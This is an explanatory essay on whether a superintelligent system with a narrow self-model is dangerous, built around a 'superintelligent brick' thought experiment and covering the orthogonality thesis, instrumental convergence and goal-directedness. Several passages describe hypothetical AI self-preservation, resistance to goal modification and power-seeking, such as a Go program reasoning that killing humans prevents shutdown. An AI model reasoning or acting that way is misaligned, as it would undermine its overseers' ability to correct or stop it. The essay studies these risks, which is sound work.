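# Whether a superhuman intelligence with a narrow self-model is a threat: how capability relates to goals

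## The brick thought experiment and the terms it needs

Philosophers of mind and researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause harm, disagree about how far a system's intelligence determines its goals. Intelligence here means, roughly, how well a system can work things out, and its goals are what it is trying to achieve. If greater intelligence by itself brought larger ambitions, every sufficiently intelligent system would eventually compete with people for control of the future, no matter who built it or why. Otherwise, a system could reason better than any human and still want little or nothing, and the danger from it would depend on other facts about it.

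Suppose a brick understands the world better than any human. It can follow any proof, forecast an election and spot the flaw in a bridge design. It also believes that it is a brick, a lump of fired clay that lies where somebody put it. The question is whether anyone should fear this brick.

One quick answer is yes, because anything that much cleverer than people will sooner or later get what it wants. Another is no, because a thing that thinks it is a brick isn't going anywhere. Both answers add something to the description. The description covers the brick's understanding and its opinion of itself. It leaves open whether the brick wants anything, whether it has any way of affecting the world, and whether its opinion of itself is true. At least four different objects fit:

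1. The inert brick has superhuman understanding, no goals and no outputs. Nothing it works out ever leaves the clay. It seems about as dangerous as an encyclopaedia that nobody can open.
2. The answering brick replies to questions, and has no preference about what its answers bring about. It seems safe too, at least until one wonders who is putting the questions.
3. The self-preserving brick has a single final goal, which is to remain an intact brick. That sounds harmless, since ordinary bricks last for centuries by lying still. (On the other hand, people demolish walls.)
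4. The mistaken brick has a goal about the world and the means to pursue it, such as a network connection, but believes that it is a powerless brick. It seems safe for as long as the belief lasts.

These are first impressions, and some of them are shakier than others.

Some serious proposals resemble the inert and answering bricks. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2025) proposed "Scientist AIs", which put understanding before goal-seeking, as a safer path than AI agents. He sees risks of self-preservation, deception and loss of human control in agents, and would use Scientist AIs to monitor them and act as guardrails. A guardrail has to output something, so his proposal is closer to the answering brick than to the inert one. Eric Drexler's 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute describes a different arrangement, in which a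 growing collection of AI services, directed by concrete human goals, achieves superintelligent-level performance without needing a single opaque agent in charge.

### A simple picture of an agent

To say what separates the four bricks, it helps to take an agent apart. An agent, in the simple picture, has a world-model, which predicts what would happen after each action available to the system. It has a criterion, which gives every predicted outcome a score. And it has a search, which goes through the actions and picks the one with the best expected score:

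$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \in A} \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, V(o)$$

Here $A$ is the set of available actions, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability that the world-model assigns to outcome $o$ if the system takes action $a$, and $V(o)$ is the score that the criterion gives to $o$. An action with a 60% chance of scoring 10 and a 40% chance of scoring 0 has an expected score of 6, so it ranks above an action that is certain to score 5.

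Capability, or intelligence, here means how well a system can predict, plan and solve problems, whatever it uses these abilities for. In the picture, capability is the quality of $P$ and of the search. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" in nearly the same way, for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

Other writers include goals in the definition of intelligence. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, defines it as the ability to maximise some utility function, a rule that, like $V$, assigns a number to each outcome. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, describes instrumental intelligence as being good at achieving goals. Read strictly, these definitions make the inert brick a contradiction in terms, because a system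 without a $V$ has nothing to maximise. A looser reading of "ability" could count a system as intelligent if it would do well once somebody gave it a utility function. A definition without goals avoids the problem, since it would be odd for a choice of vocabulary to decide whether such a brick is possible.

A final goal is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom's example is the tax return. Humans have no drive to fill one out, but people with all sorts of aims do it to avoid trouble that would get in the way of those aims. In the picture, the final goal is $V$. Instrumental goals have no component of their own. They are steps in whichever plan scores best in the search, so a change in circumstances can remove them without changing $V$. Häggström calls working out such steps a hallmark of intelligence,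 which fits the picture, since the search is the component that finds them.

Bostrom observes that intelligent search for good plans can serve any goal. One can replace $V$ with another criterion without changing the world-model or the search. This is the intuition behind his orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal.

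Ambition is how much of the world, and how much of the future, a system acts to change or control. It depends on what the system does to pursue its goal, rather than on the goal's subject matter. Two of Bostrom's examples of goals that an AI could have are counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and, much broader in subject, making as many paperclips as possible across all the space and time it can reach. Even with the same sand-counting goal, a machine that fenced off Boracay to keep the count accurate would be more ambitious than one that only walked along the beach counting.

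Ambition also differs from reach, since a system can model a distant galaxy without acting on it. In The Inside View's interview *Joscha Bach on how to stop worrying and love AI*, Bach, an AI researcher, says that the matter is ultimately "about agency, not about intelligence", and defines agency as the ability to change the future. His focus on agency is a useful correction to talk of intelligence alone, but a system can have that ability without using it, and ambition is about its use. A related term, goal-directedness, means the degree to which a system chooses its outputs for their predicted effects on the world.

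A self-model is a system's representation of what it is, where it is and what it can do. The part that describes what kind of thing the system is, and how such things behave, is its self-concept. "I am a brick, and bricks lie still" is a self-concept. In the picture, the self-model is part of the world-model, and it matters in practice because the search uses it to determine which actions are available. Bach uses "self-model" for something richer, a story that a brain tells itself about a person, which then drives the organism's behaviour. The simpler sense is enough to describe the bricks.

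A separate question is how much a system can do without any self-model. One bet on the blog Astral Codex Ten is that computers without self-awareness can do everything people think requires it. Even if that is right, a planner may still need a list of its own available actions, because self-awareness usually means more than having such a list.

Last, a threat is a system that could cause serious harm and that, given its dispositions, access and users, has a real chance of doing so. None of these factors alone determines whether a system is a threat, and access and users are outside the system.

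### What each brick lacks

The inert brick has a superb world-model but no $V$ to maximise, and its $A$ is empty, so it has nothing to choose between. Its self-concept is accurate as far as its behaviour goes.

The answering brick has actions, which are the answers it could give, but it scores them by whether they are correct and has no criterion for scoring what happens in the world afterwards. Suppose an engineer asks whether a bridge will hold a forty-tonne lorry. A system with a preference about traffic would consider what the engineer would do after each answer, and might slant its reply towards the outcome it prefers. The answering brick would only calculate whether the steel can bear the load and report the result.

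The self-preserving brick has all three parts, and they all work. $V$ gives 1 to futures in which the brick is whole and 0 to all others. It is hard to think of a narrower goal, but a narrow $V$ does not limit which member of $A$ the search picks. The search picks "lie still" only if the world-model predicts that lying still is the best way to stay whole.

The mistaken brick has a criterion and a search, and its world-model is wrong only in the entry for itself. The search can consider only $\hat{A}$, the actions that the self-model lists, as opposed to $A$, the actions that the brick could really take. If $\hat{A}$ contains only "lie here", the best action is to lie here, whatever $V$ is. A mistaken brick whose $V$ favors curing malaria will therefore behave identically to one whose $V$ favors flooding Europe, and from the outside both will look like the inert brick. If something corrects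 the entry, the two mistaken bricks will behave differently from each other and from the inert brick.

That correction might come from the brick's own intelligence. Max Tegmark, in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), suggests that an AI trying to model the world better may naturally try to model its own workings too. This is a conjecture, but it suggests a difficulty with the mistaken brick, which supposedly understands the world better than anyone yet is wrong about itself, a part of that world.

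### The chess program

Chess programs overtook the best human players long ago, and a traditional one shows the three parts. Its world-model is the rules of the game and a record of the current position, which together determine where the pieces stand after any move. Its criterion gives the highest score to a win, less to a draw and least to a loss, with an estimate for positions too far from the end to calculate. Its search goes through the program's moves, the opponent's replies and so on, on the assumption that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program. Winning is the final goal and keeping the queen is instrumental, so the program will sacrifice the queen if the search finds that this leads to a forced checkmate.

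The chess program searches only positions on the board, and its goal extends no further than the end of the game. It protects its king but not the computer it runs on, because no position in its search tree represents someone pulling out the plug. Searching thirty moves ahead instead of twenty improves its chess, but the search still includes only legal moves, so it can't find actions such as bribing the opponent.

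So superhuman capability of a kind can coexist with almost no ambition, but this carries over to the brick less than one might hope. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a philosophy paper, reports Susan Schneider's distinction between "savant" AI and superintelligence, which exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. The chess program is a savant, and it leaves the plug alone because its model of the world doesn't include one. The brick's model includes plugs, demolition crews and electricity markets, so if the brick is modest, it must be because it lacks a criterion, has one it can satisfy with little effort, or is wrong about what it can do.

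The traditional program is also unusually easy to inspect, because programmers wrote its criterion and can read it. Scott Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that developers who instead train a system by rewarding success teach it to win at chess but have no idea what it is learning. He compares this to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced creatures that wanted sex, a difference that mattered little until birth control. The world-model, criterion and search in a trained network aren't labelled, and the network may not divide neatly into those parts.

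The world-model creates a related problem. *AIs will be dangerous because unbounded optimizing power leads to existential risk*, an essay on the technology blogging platform HackerNoon, points out that an AI's goals concern the world as the AI understands it, while powerful actions tend to have consequences that nobody expected. The criterion therefore cannot account for anything the model omits. This is harmless in a chess program, which can only move pieces, but a system that controlled a power grid could do damage that its model left out.

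### Two errors

The brick thought experiment helps readers avoid two opposite mistakes. One is to infer ambition from intelligence. People who make this mistake picture a very clever human and assume that any mind that intelligent would also have human desires. Bostrom replies that evolution gave living creatures their concern with food, injury, offspring and reputation, and that an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

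The mistake also has a less obvious form. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* sets out the standard argument for catastrophe to look for gaps in it. It lists one route in which superhuman AI gradually comes to control the future because its greater intelligence makes power and resources more available to it than to humans. Power could be just as available to the brick without the brick ever seeking it, so the argument needs a further premise that the AI would seek power. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, also distinguishes a system's power from its motives. It treats the ability to amplify one's intelligence as a power and valuing the improvement as a motive, and argues that an intelligence explosion (runaway self-improvement) would require both.

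The other mistake is to infer that an AI is safe because its goals are modest. *It's not Intelligence* (2016), a post on the philosophy blog Conscious Entities, holds that AIs would need desires, plans and intentions to take over. This seems right about deliberate takeover. A reader commenting on the post goes further, concluding that if people never build in the motivation to take over, they will probably have little to worry about. The commenter adds that people have handled unintended consequences so far, and that more intelligent systems will misunderstand their instructions less often. They may misunderstand less, but the self-preserving brick doesn't misunderstand its instructions at all. It has exactly the goal in its description, and nobody built in a wish to rule anything. Whether it would seek power anyway depends on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different final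 goals give reason for the same instrumental goals, such as survival and resources.

Something can cause harm without having a goal. In *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, Rao argues against the fear that AI will turn on humanity, but he shares ordinary fears about technology. Bridges collapse, and a faulty autopilot update could disable whole fleets of cars and cause pile-ups. A bridge has no self-concept, and engineers judge its safety by the load it carries and the people underneath.

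## Does greater intelligence fix what a system wants?

Swapping one criterion $V$ for another is easy on paper. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that the same swap is possible in any mind, however intelligent. If the thesis is true, nobody can infer what the brick wants from how much it understands. If it is false, enough understanding might lead a system to want particular things, and the brick's intelligence might make it less modest.

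### What Bostrom claimed

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other, and holds that almost every point on it is a possible agent. He qualifies this claim in two ways. "In principle" restricts it to what is logically possible, and he adds in a footnote that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal, even for people who knew how to build the intelligent part. "More or less" allows for exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for very complicated motives. A goal must also connect with a system's decisions to count as its goal, which takes some processing power. And an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

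The thesis has a background in the work of the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. Someone who believes it is raining takes an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. If Hume was right, an AI could learn every truth, including truths about what is good, and still have no new motive.

Bostrom's case doesn't depend on Hume's theory, which many philosophers reject. Even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, he needs only one of three things to be possible. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override those beliefs. It might become arbitrarily intelligent without ever acquiring them. Or somebody might build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a human belief or desire, and which steers towards whatever its builders chose. The first possibility seems the weakest, because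 it assumes that the desire would survive the increase in intelligence, which is roughly what his critics doubt.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, since some philosophers make good aims part of being rational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares normally about his future pleasures and pains, except those that will happen on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says such a man could still be superb at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence. Several of the objections below are to the narrowness of this definition.

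### Paying for paperclips

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, states a weak and a strong form of the thesis. The weak form says that for any feasible goal, some possible agent pursues it well. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, complicated or inefficient. Building a mind that wants paperclips would then be harder than building a mind only to the extent that paperclips are hard to get.

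The argument for the strong form starts with some aliens, who credibly offer humanity a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip it makes. It runs like this:

1. People who took the offer would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would yield, or searching for plans that yield a lot of them.
2. These are questions of fact, and the answers don't depend on why anybody is asking.
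3. So an agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake, with nobody paying it, could find the same answers and act on them just as well.

Humans paid to make paperclips would still eat and study physics, because they would see that both lead to more paperclips. An agent that wanted only paperclips could see this too. A sufficiently intelligent agent would already have thought of any better way to make paperclips that a critic knows, so the critic has no reason to expect it to fall behind for lack of curiosity.

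Arbital states the general version of the thesis using a scoring rule $U$. If aliens paid you to bring about outcomes with a high $U$, an agent that wants high $U$ for its own sake could do at least as well as you. An agent that wants the number of apples on a table to be both even and odd would fail, but this doesn't count against the thesis, because nobody could do it for any fee either.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise, which would be false if an agent could keep wanting paperclips only by failing to notice how pointless they are. The paid humans could then outthink the agent, because they know exactly why they are pursuing paperclips and don't need to overlook anything. Arbital accepts that a discovery of this kind would refute the strong form of the thesis. It also counts against the thesis any special difficulty in staying devoted to $U$, or in designing a successor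 that is. The thesis is therefore riskier and more interesting than a definition, but the aliens example settles only half of it. The example shows that *finding* paperclip plans is no harder for a mind that loves paperclips, but leaves open whether the mind would keep loving them.

One argument holds that an agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now, and so has a reason to keep it. Gandhi, who does not want anyone murdered, would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee what he would do after taking it. A paperclip maximiser would likewise refuse to rewrite itself to care about all sentient life, since this would lead to fewer paperclips. As one reader points out in the comments under the article, the argument does not show whether the agent could keep its goal while becoming enormously more capable.

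Arbital's crudest argument relies on the number of possible minds. If it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible minds, and the claim that none of them wants paperclips has that many chances to be false. But some of those minds presumably also believe that $2+2=5$, and one would expect them to have trouble elsewhere. The same reader compares the argument to saying that there are so many integers that one of them must have two different prime factorisations, which is provably false. The payment argument is better because it offers a reason why loving paperclips wouldn't spoil the rest of a mind's thinking, whereas nobody has offered a comparable reason why bad arithmetic wouldn't.

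### What a sceptic has to deny

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, defended the orthogonality thesis by asking what its opponents would have to believe. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, he first concedes that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, and goals so complicated that writing them down would take five planets' worth of material. The remaining claim is that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

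This is fairly easy to support in pure theory. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given. No computer could run it, so Armstrong imagines an AIXI-like designer, with the same impossible resources, whose task is to design an agent that could exist in the real world and would serve the designer's goal. If the designer can succeed, such an agent is possible.

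Suppose that for some goal $G$ no efficient real-world agent is possible. Then neither training nor evolution could ever produce one, and a human society with a million years, huge resources and every incentive to design one would fail. A rich society that badly wanted to achieve $G$ by its own efforts would also fail, because if it succeeded it would itself be an efficient agent with goal $G$. Armstrong finds this last consequence contrary to everything we know about human nature. That seems right when $G$ is making paperclips. But the society might want $G$ only because somebody is threatening it, so the example shows that clever beings can pursue $G$ effectively. A critic could still deny that any of them could want $G$ for its own sake.

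Armstrong has an ingenious answer to this. A person with a gun to their head will pursue almost any aim in great detail, without becoming less intelligent. A single machine could contain both the gunman and the victim. The gunman can be a simple program that measures progress towards $G$ and punishes the rest of the system when there isn't any. The rest of the system, like the victim, only wants to avoid punishment. But the machine as a whole pursues $G$, so this difference in motive would matter little to people in its way.

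Armstrong thinks the orthogonality thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman AI, because the process that produces such a system, perhaps directed evolution or repeated self-improvement, might be unable to reach every goal. He distinguishes two versions of this worry. In incompleteness, large categories of goals are out of reach. In convergence, every superintelligence that people could design ends up with one of a small set of goals. Convergence would have to hold even against designers who saw it coming and did everything they could to prevent it, including designers who were themselves AIs with strange aims. Armstrong considers that very unlikely, but he admits that his argument works less well against incompleteness.

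His best argument for the superhuman case uses something very like the answering brick. An oracle, in his sense, is a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, such as what would follow from a given policy. He pairs one with a human-level AI that has goal $G$. The human-level AI asks the oracle what each of its options would lead to and takes the one that is best for $G$. Together they form a superintelligent agent with goal $G$, so anyone who denies that such an agent is possible must also deny that the oracle is possible. The argument has a small gap because the human-level AI still has to think of the options or get the oracle to suggest some. But if the answering brick is possible at all, it is hard to see why it would work only for partners with certain goals.

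An earlier draft, *General purpose intelligence*, claimed that people who could build human-level AI could build it with any goal. The published paper claims only that they could build it with an extremely broad range of goals. It also says that its arguments make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but don't prove it. For those agents, Armstrong defends the weaker claim that high intelligence constrains an agent's final goals extremely little.

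### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

Many people use the orthogonality thesis as one step in an argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct that argument as combining the thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They are willing to accept both, but object that "intelligence" means something different in each. The premise about control is about general intelligence, the human kind and more of it, while the orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill in reaching a goal that somebody else has set.

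Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with an army. A foot soldier finds good ways of carrying out an order, while a general has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. If "intelligence" means the foot soldier's kind in both premises, a Go program will never think about anything except the board, however good it becomes, so it is no danger to anybody. To become dangerous, it would have to think beyond the game and notice, for instance, that people can switch it off. But Müller and Cannon argue that a system capable of this could go further and ask whether winning at Go is worth it. Humans do revise their goals on reflection, and it is unclear why a much more intelligent system would be unable to.

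Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved Go program, AlphaGo+++, and list thoughts it might have. As they see it, believers in the standard argument allow it to think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But those believers apparently don't allow it to think that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, or that some things matter more than Go. Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

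Häggström replies that "accessible" could mean either that a machine can consider an idea or that it would accept it. A superintelligent Go player can consider whether bribery is dishonourable, since humans can. Whether it would conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them, other things being equal, depends on whether that is true, because greater intelligence makes a mind less likely to reach false conclusions, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the machine would be right to conclude that keeping a promise isn't better when it makes no difference to the number of wins.

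He gives a similar account of how a paperclip maximiser would reflect on its goal. Suppose something prompts it to ask whether it should preserve ecosystems instead. It needs a standard to compare the two goals, and its standard is still the number of paperclips. Switching would mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. There are exceptions. In one of his examples, a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser converts to ecosystem preservation, and promises $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The maximiser converts because it expects that to result in more paperclips.

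This answers the charge that the line is arbitrary. A system that reasons only to win at Go can use the thought about the off switch but not the thought about honour, because only the first helps it win. All the intelligence that the risk argument needs can then be instrumental, including the general's. But Häggström doesn't fully answer the human example. People do seem to change their deepest goals without first checking that the old goals would approve. He suggests that this comes from confusion, because humans don't clearly know what their final goals are, if they have any. That may be so, but then his paperclip maximiser will reliably keep its goal only if it has one clear final goal and knows what it is, and intelligence doesn't guarantee that either.

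### Would a good enough reasoner see what is worth doing?

The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't rise above its narrow view and see that ecosystems are worth more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser, because its goal would have been something like "make paperclips until a worthier goal turns up".

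Moral realists, who hold that some things are objectively good or bad whatever anyone thinks, have reason to be dissatisfied with that answer. A superintelligence would work out mathematics far beyond what humans know. If there are also moral facts, it would be strange for it to miss them. It would be stranger still if it had studied moral philosophy more thoroughly than any philosopher, perhaps to get better at manipulating people, and never applied any of it to its own plans.

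But this refutes the thesis only if there is an objectively correct morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and discovering it compels the agent to act on it. Häggström calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order, and philosophers dispute every part of it. If the correct morality were the Ten Commandments, a Go-playing superintelligence could accurately count the violations in each of its plans and still care only about Go. Bostrom adds that a brilliant planner might lack the faculty needed to fully comprehend moral facts. Arbital argues that defining terms so that such a machine doesn't "truly understand" goodness, or isn't "really" intelligent, doesn't change what the machine can build.

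Häggström acknowledges that most of his reasoning fails if the Tall Order holds. He also acknowledges that his answer to Lindenfors is a little circular, because it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal of that kind. He doubts the Tall Order but gives it a probability above zero.

People usually offer the moral realist objection as reassurance, but it may not be very reassuring. Bostrom once considered what would follow if the correct morality told everyone to maximise pleasure. A machine that obeyed it would have reason to convert all available matter into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are inefficient by that measure, so it would have reason to convert them too. The objection also implies that the self-preserving brick would not stay passive. If understanding what is good compels a system to pursue it, and there is a great deal of good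 to do, then a brick that understood everything would set out to do good, just as the paperclip maximiser would.

Steve Petersen, a philosopher, reaches a related conclusion without starting from moral facts. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen 2016) begins with the practical problem that nobody can write down a complex goal in advance. Programmers who wanted a system to make paperclips would have to decide whether staples count, whether paperclips 20 nanometres long or too flimsy to use count, and whether perfectly good ones count in a world with no paper left and nobody to clip it. Since programmers can't answer all such questions beforehand, a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to learn what its final goal is.

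Reasoning your way to a new final goal sounds impossible, for a reason that goes back to Hume. If a machine changes its goal for a reason, that reason seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no reason, the change is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. Petersen answers that vague goals become precise through a search for coherence, in which beliefs and goals all have to fit together and any of them can be revised. Coherence is demanding enough to guide the reasoning but too formal to be a goal itself. When Scrooge comes to value good cheer over money, he could be gaining a new final goal or finding a better means to happiness, which he always wanted. Petersen thinks there is no sharp line between the two. Once a machine has to reason about its ends as well as its means, ethics can begin to influence what it wants.

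He uses this against Bostrom's treatment of the man who ignores future Tuesdays. The philosopher Sharon Street worked out what such a life would involve. Her character Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she considers hiring thugs to drag her there, but her Tuesday self will know every detail of the plan. Hortense is working against her Tuesday self, so she no longer looks like an impeccable planner with one odd preference. She also breaks Bostrom's own rule that an agent has reason to protect its present goals from change.

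Petersen's account complicates the idea of a separate component $V$, since a learning system might not have one settled criterion that anybody could replace. That alone doesn't make the system ethical. As Petersen acknowledges, the philosopher Allan Gibbard pointed out that a thoroughly coherent Caligula could want to maximise suffering. Petersen argues, as devil's advocate, that certain beliefs any superintelligence would hold are enough to close this gap, making an ethical superintelligence more probable than Bostrom allows. The self-preserving brick would also need to reason about its goal, because its instructions don't specify whether it is still "intact" with a chipped corner or after somebody has replaced its clay grain by grain. But it could settle those questions coherently and still not care what happens to anyone else.

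### Would selection weed out thin goals?

A mind whose goal is to count sand or stay a brick may be possible, but that goal gives it no wish to spread. If many AI systems compete, or one repeatedly improves itself, the systems that want to grow might crowd out the ones that don't, until nearly all powerful systems want to grow.

Something like this could also happen inside a single mind. In the comments under the Arbital article, someone the replies call Paul imagines a powerful agent made of many internal processes, some of which get better at multiplying themselves than at serving the agent's goal. Suppressing these processes takes constant effort. An agent that only wants to expand its own influence could avoid that effort and let its character change as the processes compete. Paul also suspects that complicated goals might be slightly harder to pursue. If a system uses only a tiny fraction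 of its storage to describe its goal, most of its detailed behaviour cannot reflect that goal very closely. None of this would make a paperclip maximiser impossible, so it is compatible with the weak form of the thesis, but it would contradict the strong form, which says there is no extra difficulty at all.

The standard reply is that an agent that wants paperclips can see that growing now means more paperclips later, so it can grow as fast as an agent that values growth for its own sake. This is a good defence of the paperclip maximiser but a much weaker one of the brick. Unless something threatens it, a brick that only wants to stay whole may gain nothing from growing, and it would lose a contest of growth.

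But human demand also affects which systems exist. Ordinary bricks are common because people want them and make them, even though bricks have never competed for anything. Buyers of AI might likewise prefer systems that stay where they're put.

The cost of a small inefficiency also depends on the kind of race. The same comments include a toy model in which two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity varies at random on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. If one project carries a 5% handicap, and the two vary independently, its chance of winning is

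$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 0.95}{\sqrt{2}\,\ln 2}\right) \approx \Phi(-0.05) \approx 0.48$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. So the handicap moves the odds from 50% to about 48%. Over a long contest, in which luck evens out, it would matter more. No one has measured the handicap, if there is one, and Paul's main complaint was about the 99% confidence in the thesis that he was arguing against, given how little anybody understands about such systems.

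Arbital reports, with some uncertainty about the quotation, that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave some probability to the idea that only certain goals, perhaps only those about the system's own sensory inputs, could remain stable in a powerful system that reflects on itself. Goals that are good for humans might not be among them, so it would be a mistake to hope that the thesis fails in this way.

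### One scale or many?

Final goals have no natural order, so it is unclear how to arrange them along an axis of Bostrom's graph. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this problem and questions whether levels of intelligence have a natural order either. A chess program plays better than any human but contains no information about electrical plugs. If intelligence is a patchwork of separate abilities like this, "any level of intelligence" has no exact meaning.

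Häggström accepts that intelligence has many dimensions. He counts a change as an increase in intelligence if it improves an agent on at least one dimension and makes it worse on none. By that standard, many pairs of minds can't be ranked, such as when one is better at algebra and the other at negotiation.

A defender can give up the graph and keep the thesis by saying that for nearly any set of abilities and nearly any goal, some possible agent has both. This wording is clearer but easier to attack, because a critic can ask about each ability separately. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* offers a scenario, without evidence, in which a system cannot model social behaviour well, or can do so only with great difficulty, unless it has some real sense of social responsibility. In that case, a superhuman mathematician could still want anything, but a superhuman judge of people would have to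 care about them a little. The brick would have to care too, because it is supposed to understand everything, including people, better than any human does.

### What follows for the brick

Most of the confusion comes in the step from "possible" to "likely". *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* describes three claims that people confuse. The weakest is that almost any pairing of intelligence and goal is possible. A stronger one is that there is a substantial chance of unfriendly AI. The strongest is that intelligence and goals have next to no relationship in practice, so a superintelligence is like a random draw from an enormous space of goals and will almost certainly be hostile. When the essay's author polled readers on what the orthogonality thesis implies, 14 out of 16 chose no relationship or only an extremely weak one. In a poll with different wording, 10 out of 13 chose options about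 what is theoretically possible. The samples are tiny, and an early comment may have influenced the second poll, but the term evidently means quite different things to people who know it well.

Arguments about what is possible don't support the claim about a random draw, because nobody builds minds at random. Developers choose what to build, and hardly any of them want to destroy the world. They might mostly build limited services, but they might also find that strange, simple goals are the easiest to install. Bostrom says that an AI with a goal like counting sand would be easier to create than one with human-like values. He may well be right, but that is a claim about engineering that doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis.

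The thesis allows for a superintelligence that only wants to lie in a wall, as well as one that wants to turn the wall into paperclips. It doesn't imply a probability for either. Anyone who uses it to show that a brilliant machine could be monstrous has to accept that one could also be unambitious. The objection that nothing so clever could want as little as the brick does needs to answer the argument about the aliens and their money.

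The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. A system with a small final goal might still find extensive resources useful for achieving it, and a system might be intelligent without having any goal at all. Neither possibility contradicts Bostrom's or Armstrong's claims.

To say what a particular system would want, one needs to know how it was made. Bostrom mentions two kinds of evidence about this. If competent designers succeeded in giving a system a goal, it will pursue that goal. If they copied it from a human brain, it may keep some of that person's motives, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. Today's developers mostly train their systems. The orthogonality thesis does not address what training tends to make a system want, if anything, since the thesis would be true whether every trained system turned out gentle or every one turned out greedy.

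## Can a system be highly capable and want nothing?

The orthogonality thesis concerns which final goals an intelligent system could have, and leaves open whether it could have none. The inert brick has no goals, and the answering brick only tries to be correct. If people could realistically build such systems, much superhuman thinking could happen without any superhuman attempt to change the world. Some researchers doubt this because they suspect that a sufficiently capable mind would combine its scattered inclinations into one consistent goal, or that the ability to do difficult things is already a kind of wanting.

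### From a thermostat to a mining empire

Goal-directedness is a matter of degree. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts list of counterarguments, starts with a thermostat. A slightly better one has a cleverer rule for adjusting the heat, and a better one still also opens and closes the windows. After many improvements, the system might take every reasonably priced opportunity to keep the room at 68 degrees, including upgrading the house, paying for research, influencing the surrounding culture and building a vast mining empire. The target temperature stays the same throughout, but each machine looks for more ways to reach it than the one before.

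A utility maximiser is at the far end, always taking the action with the best expected score. No physical system can do this because the calculation is intractable, so Grace calls everything short of it a pseudo-agent, including humans. A weak pseudo-agent, in her terms, makes some outcome much more likely without looking for new ways to bring it about. She imagines a household robot made of an enormous number of reflexes, such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". This robot could tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't discover strange new ways to do it. It would also never become more of an agent unless some reflex happened to make it think about improving itself.

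The robot shows that useful behaviour doesn't require much goal-directedness. It is a less convincing model of superhuman ability, because reflexes only work in situations that a programmer or training process has already covered.

### A utility function for a brick

One might hope to detect goals by checking whether a system's behaviour maximises some utility function. Unfortunately, everything passes.

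Write a complete history as $h = (x_1, a_1, x_2, a_2, \dots)$, where $x_t$ is what the system observes at step $t$ and $a_t$ is what it then does. Let $\pi$ be the rule that gives the system's actual behaviour, whatever that is, and let $h_t$ be the history up to the moment before $a_t$. Now define

$$U_\pi(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_t = \pi(h_t) \text{ for every } t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

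The system always does what $\pi$ prescribes, so it is certain to score 1, the maximum, under $U_\pi$. For a brick, $\pi$ is "lie still" after every history, and $U_\pi$ assigns 1 to any history in which the brick lies still, so the brick also counts as a perfect maximiser by this standard.

AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the same point without symbols. Any history of behaviour is consistent with a utility function that rates that history above all others. The page credits this point to the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who used it to argue that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's logic but thinks Shah overlooks an important connection between maximising a utility function and being goal-directed.

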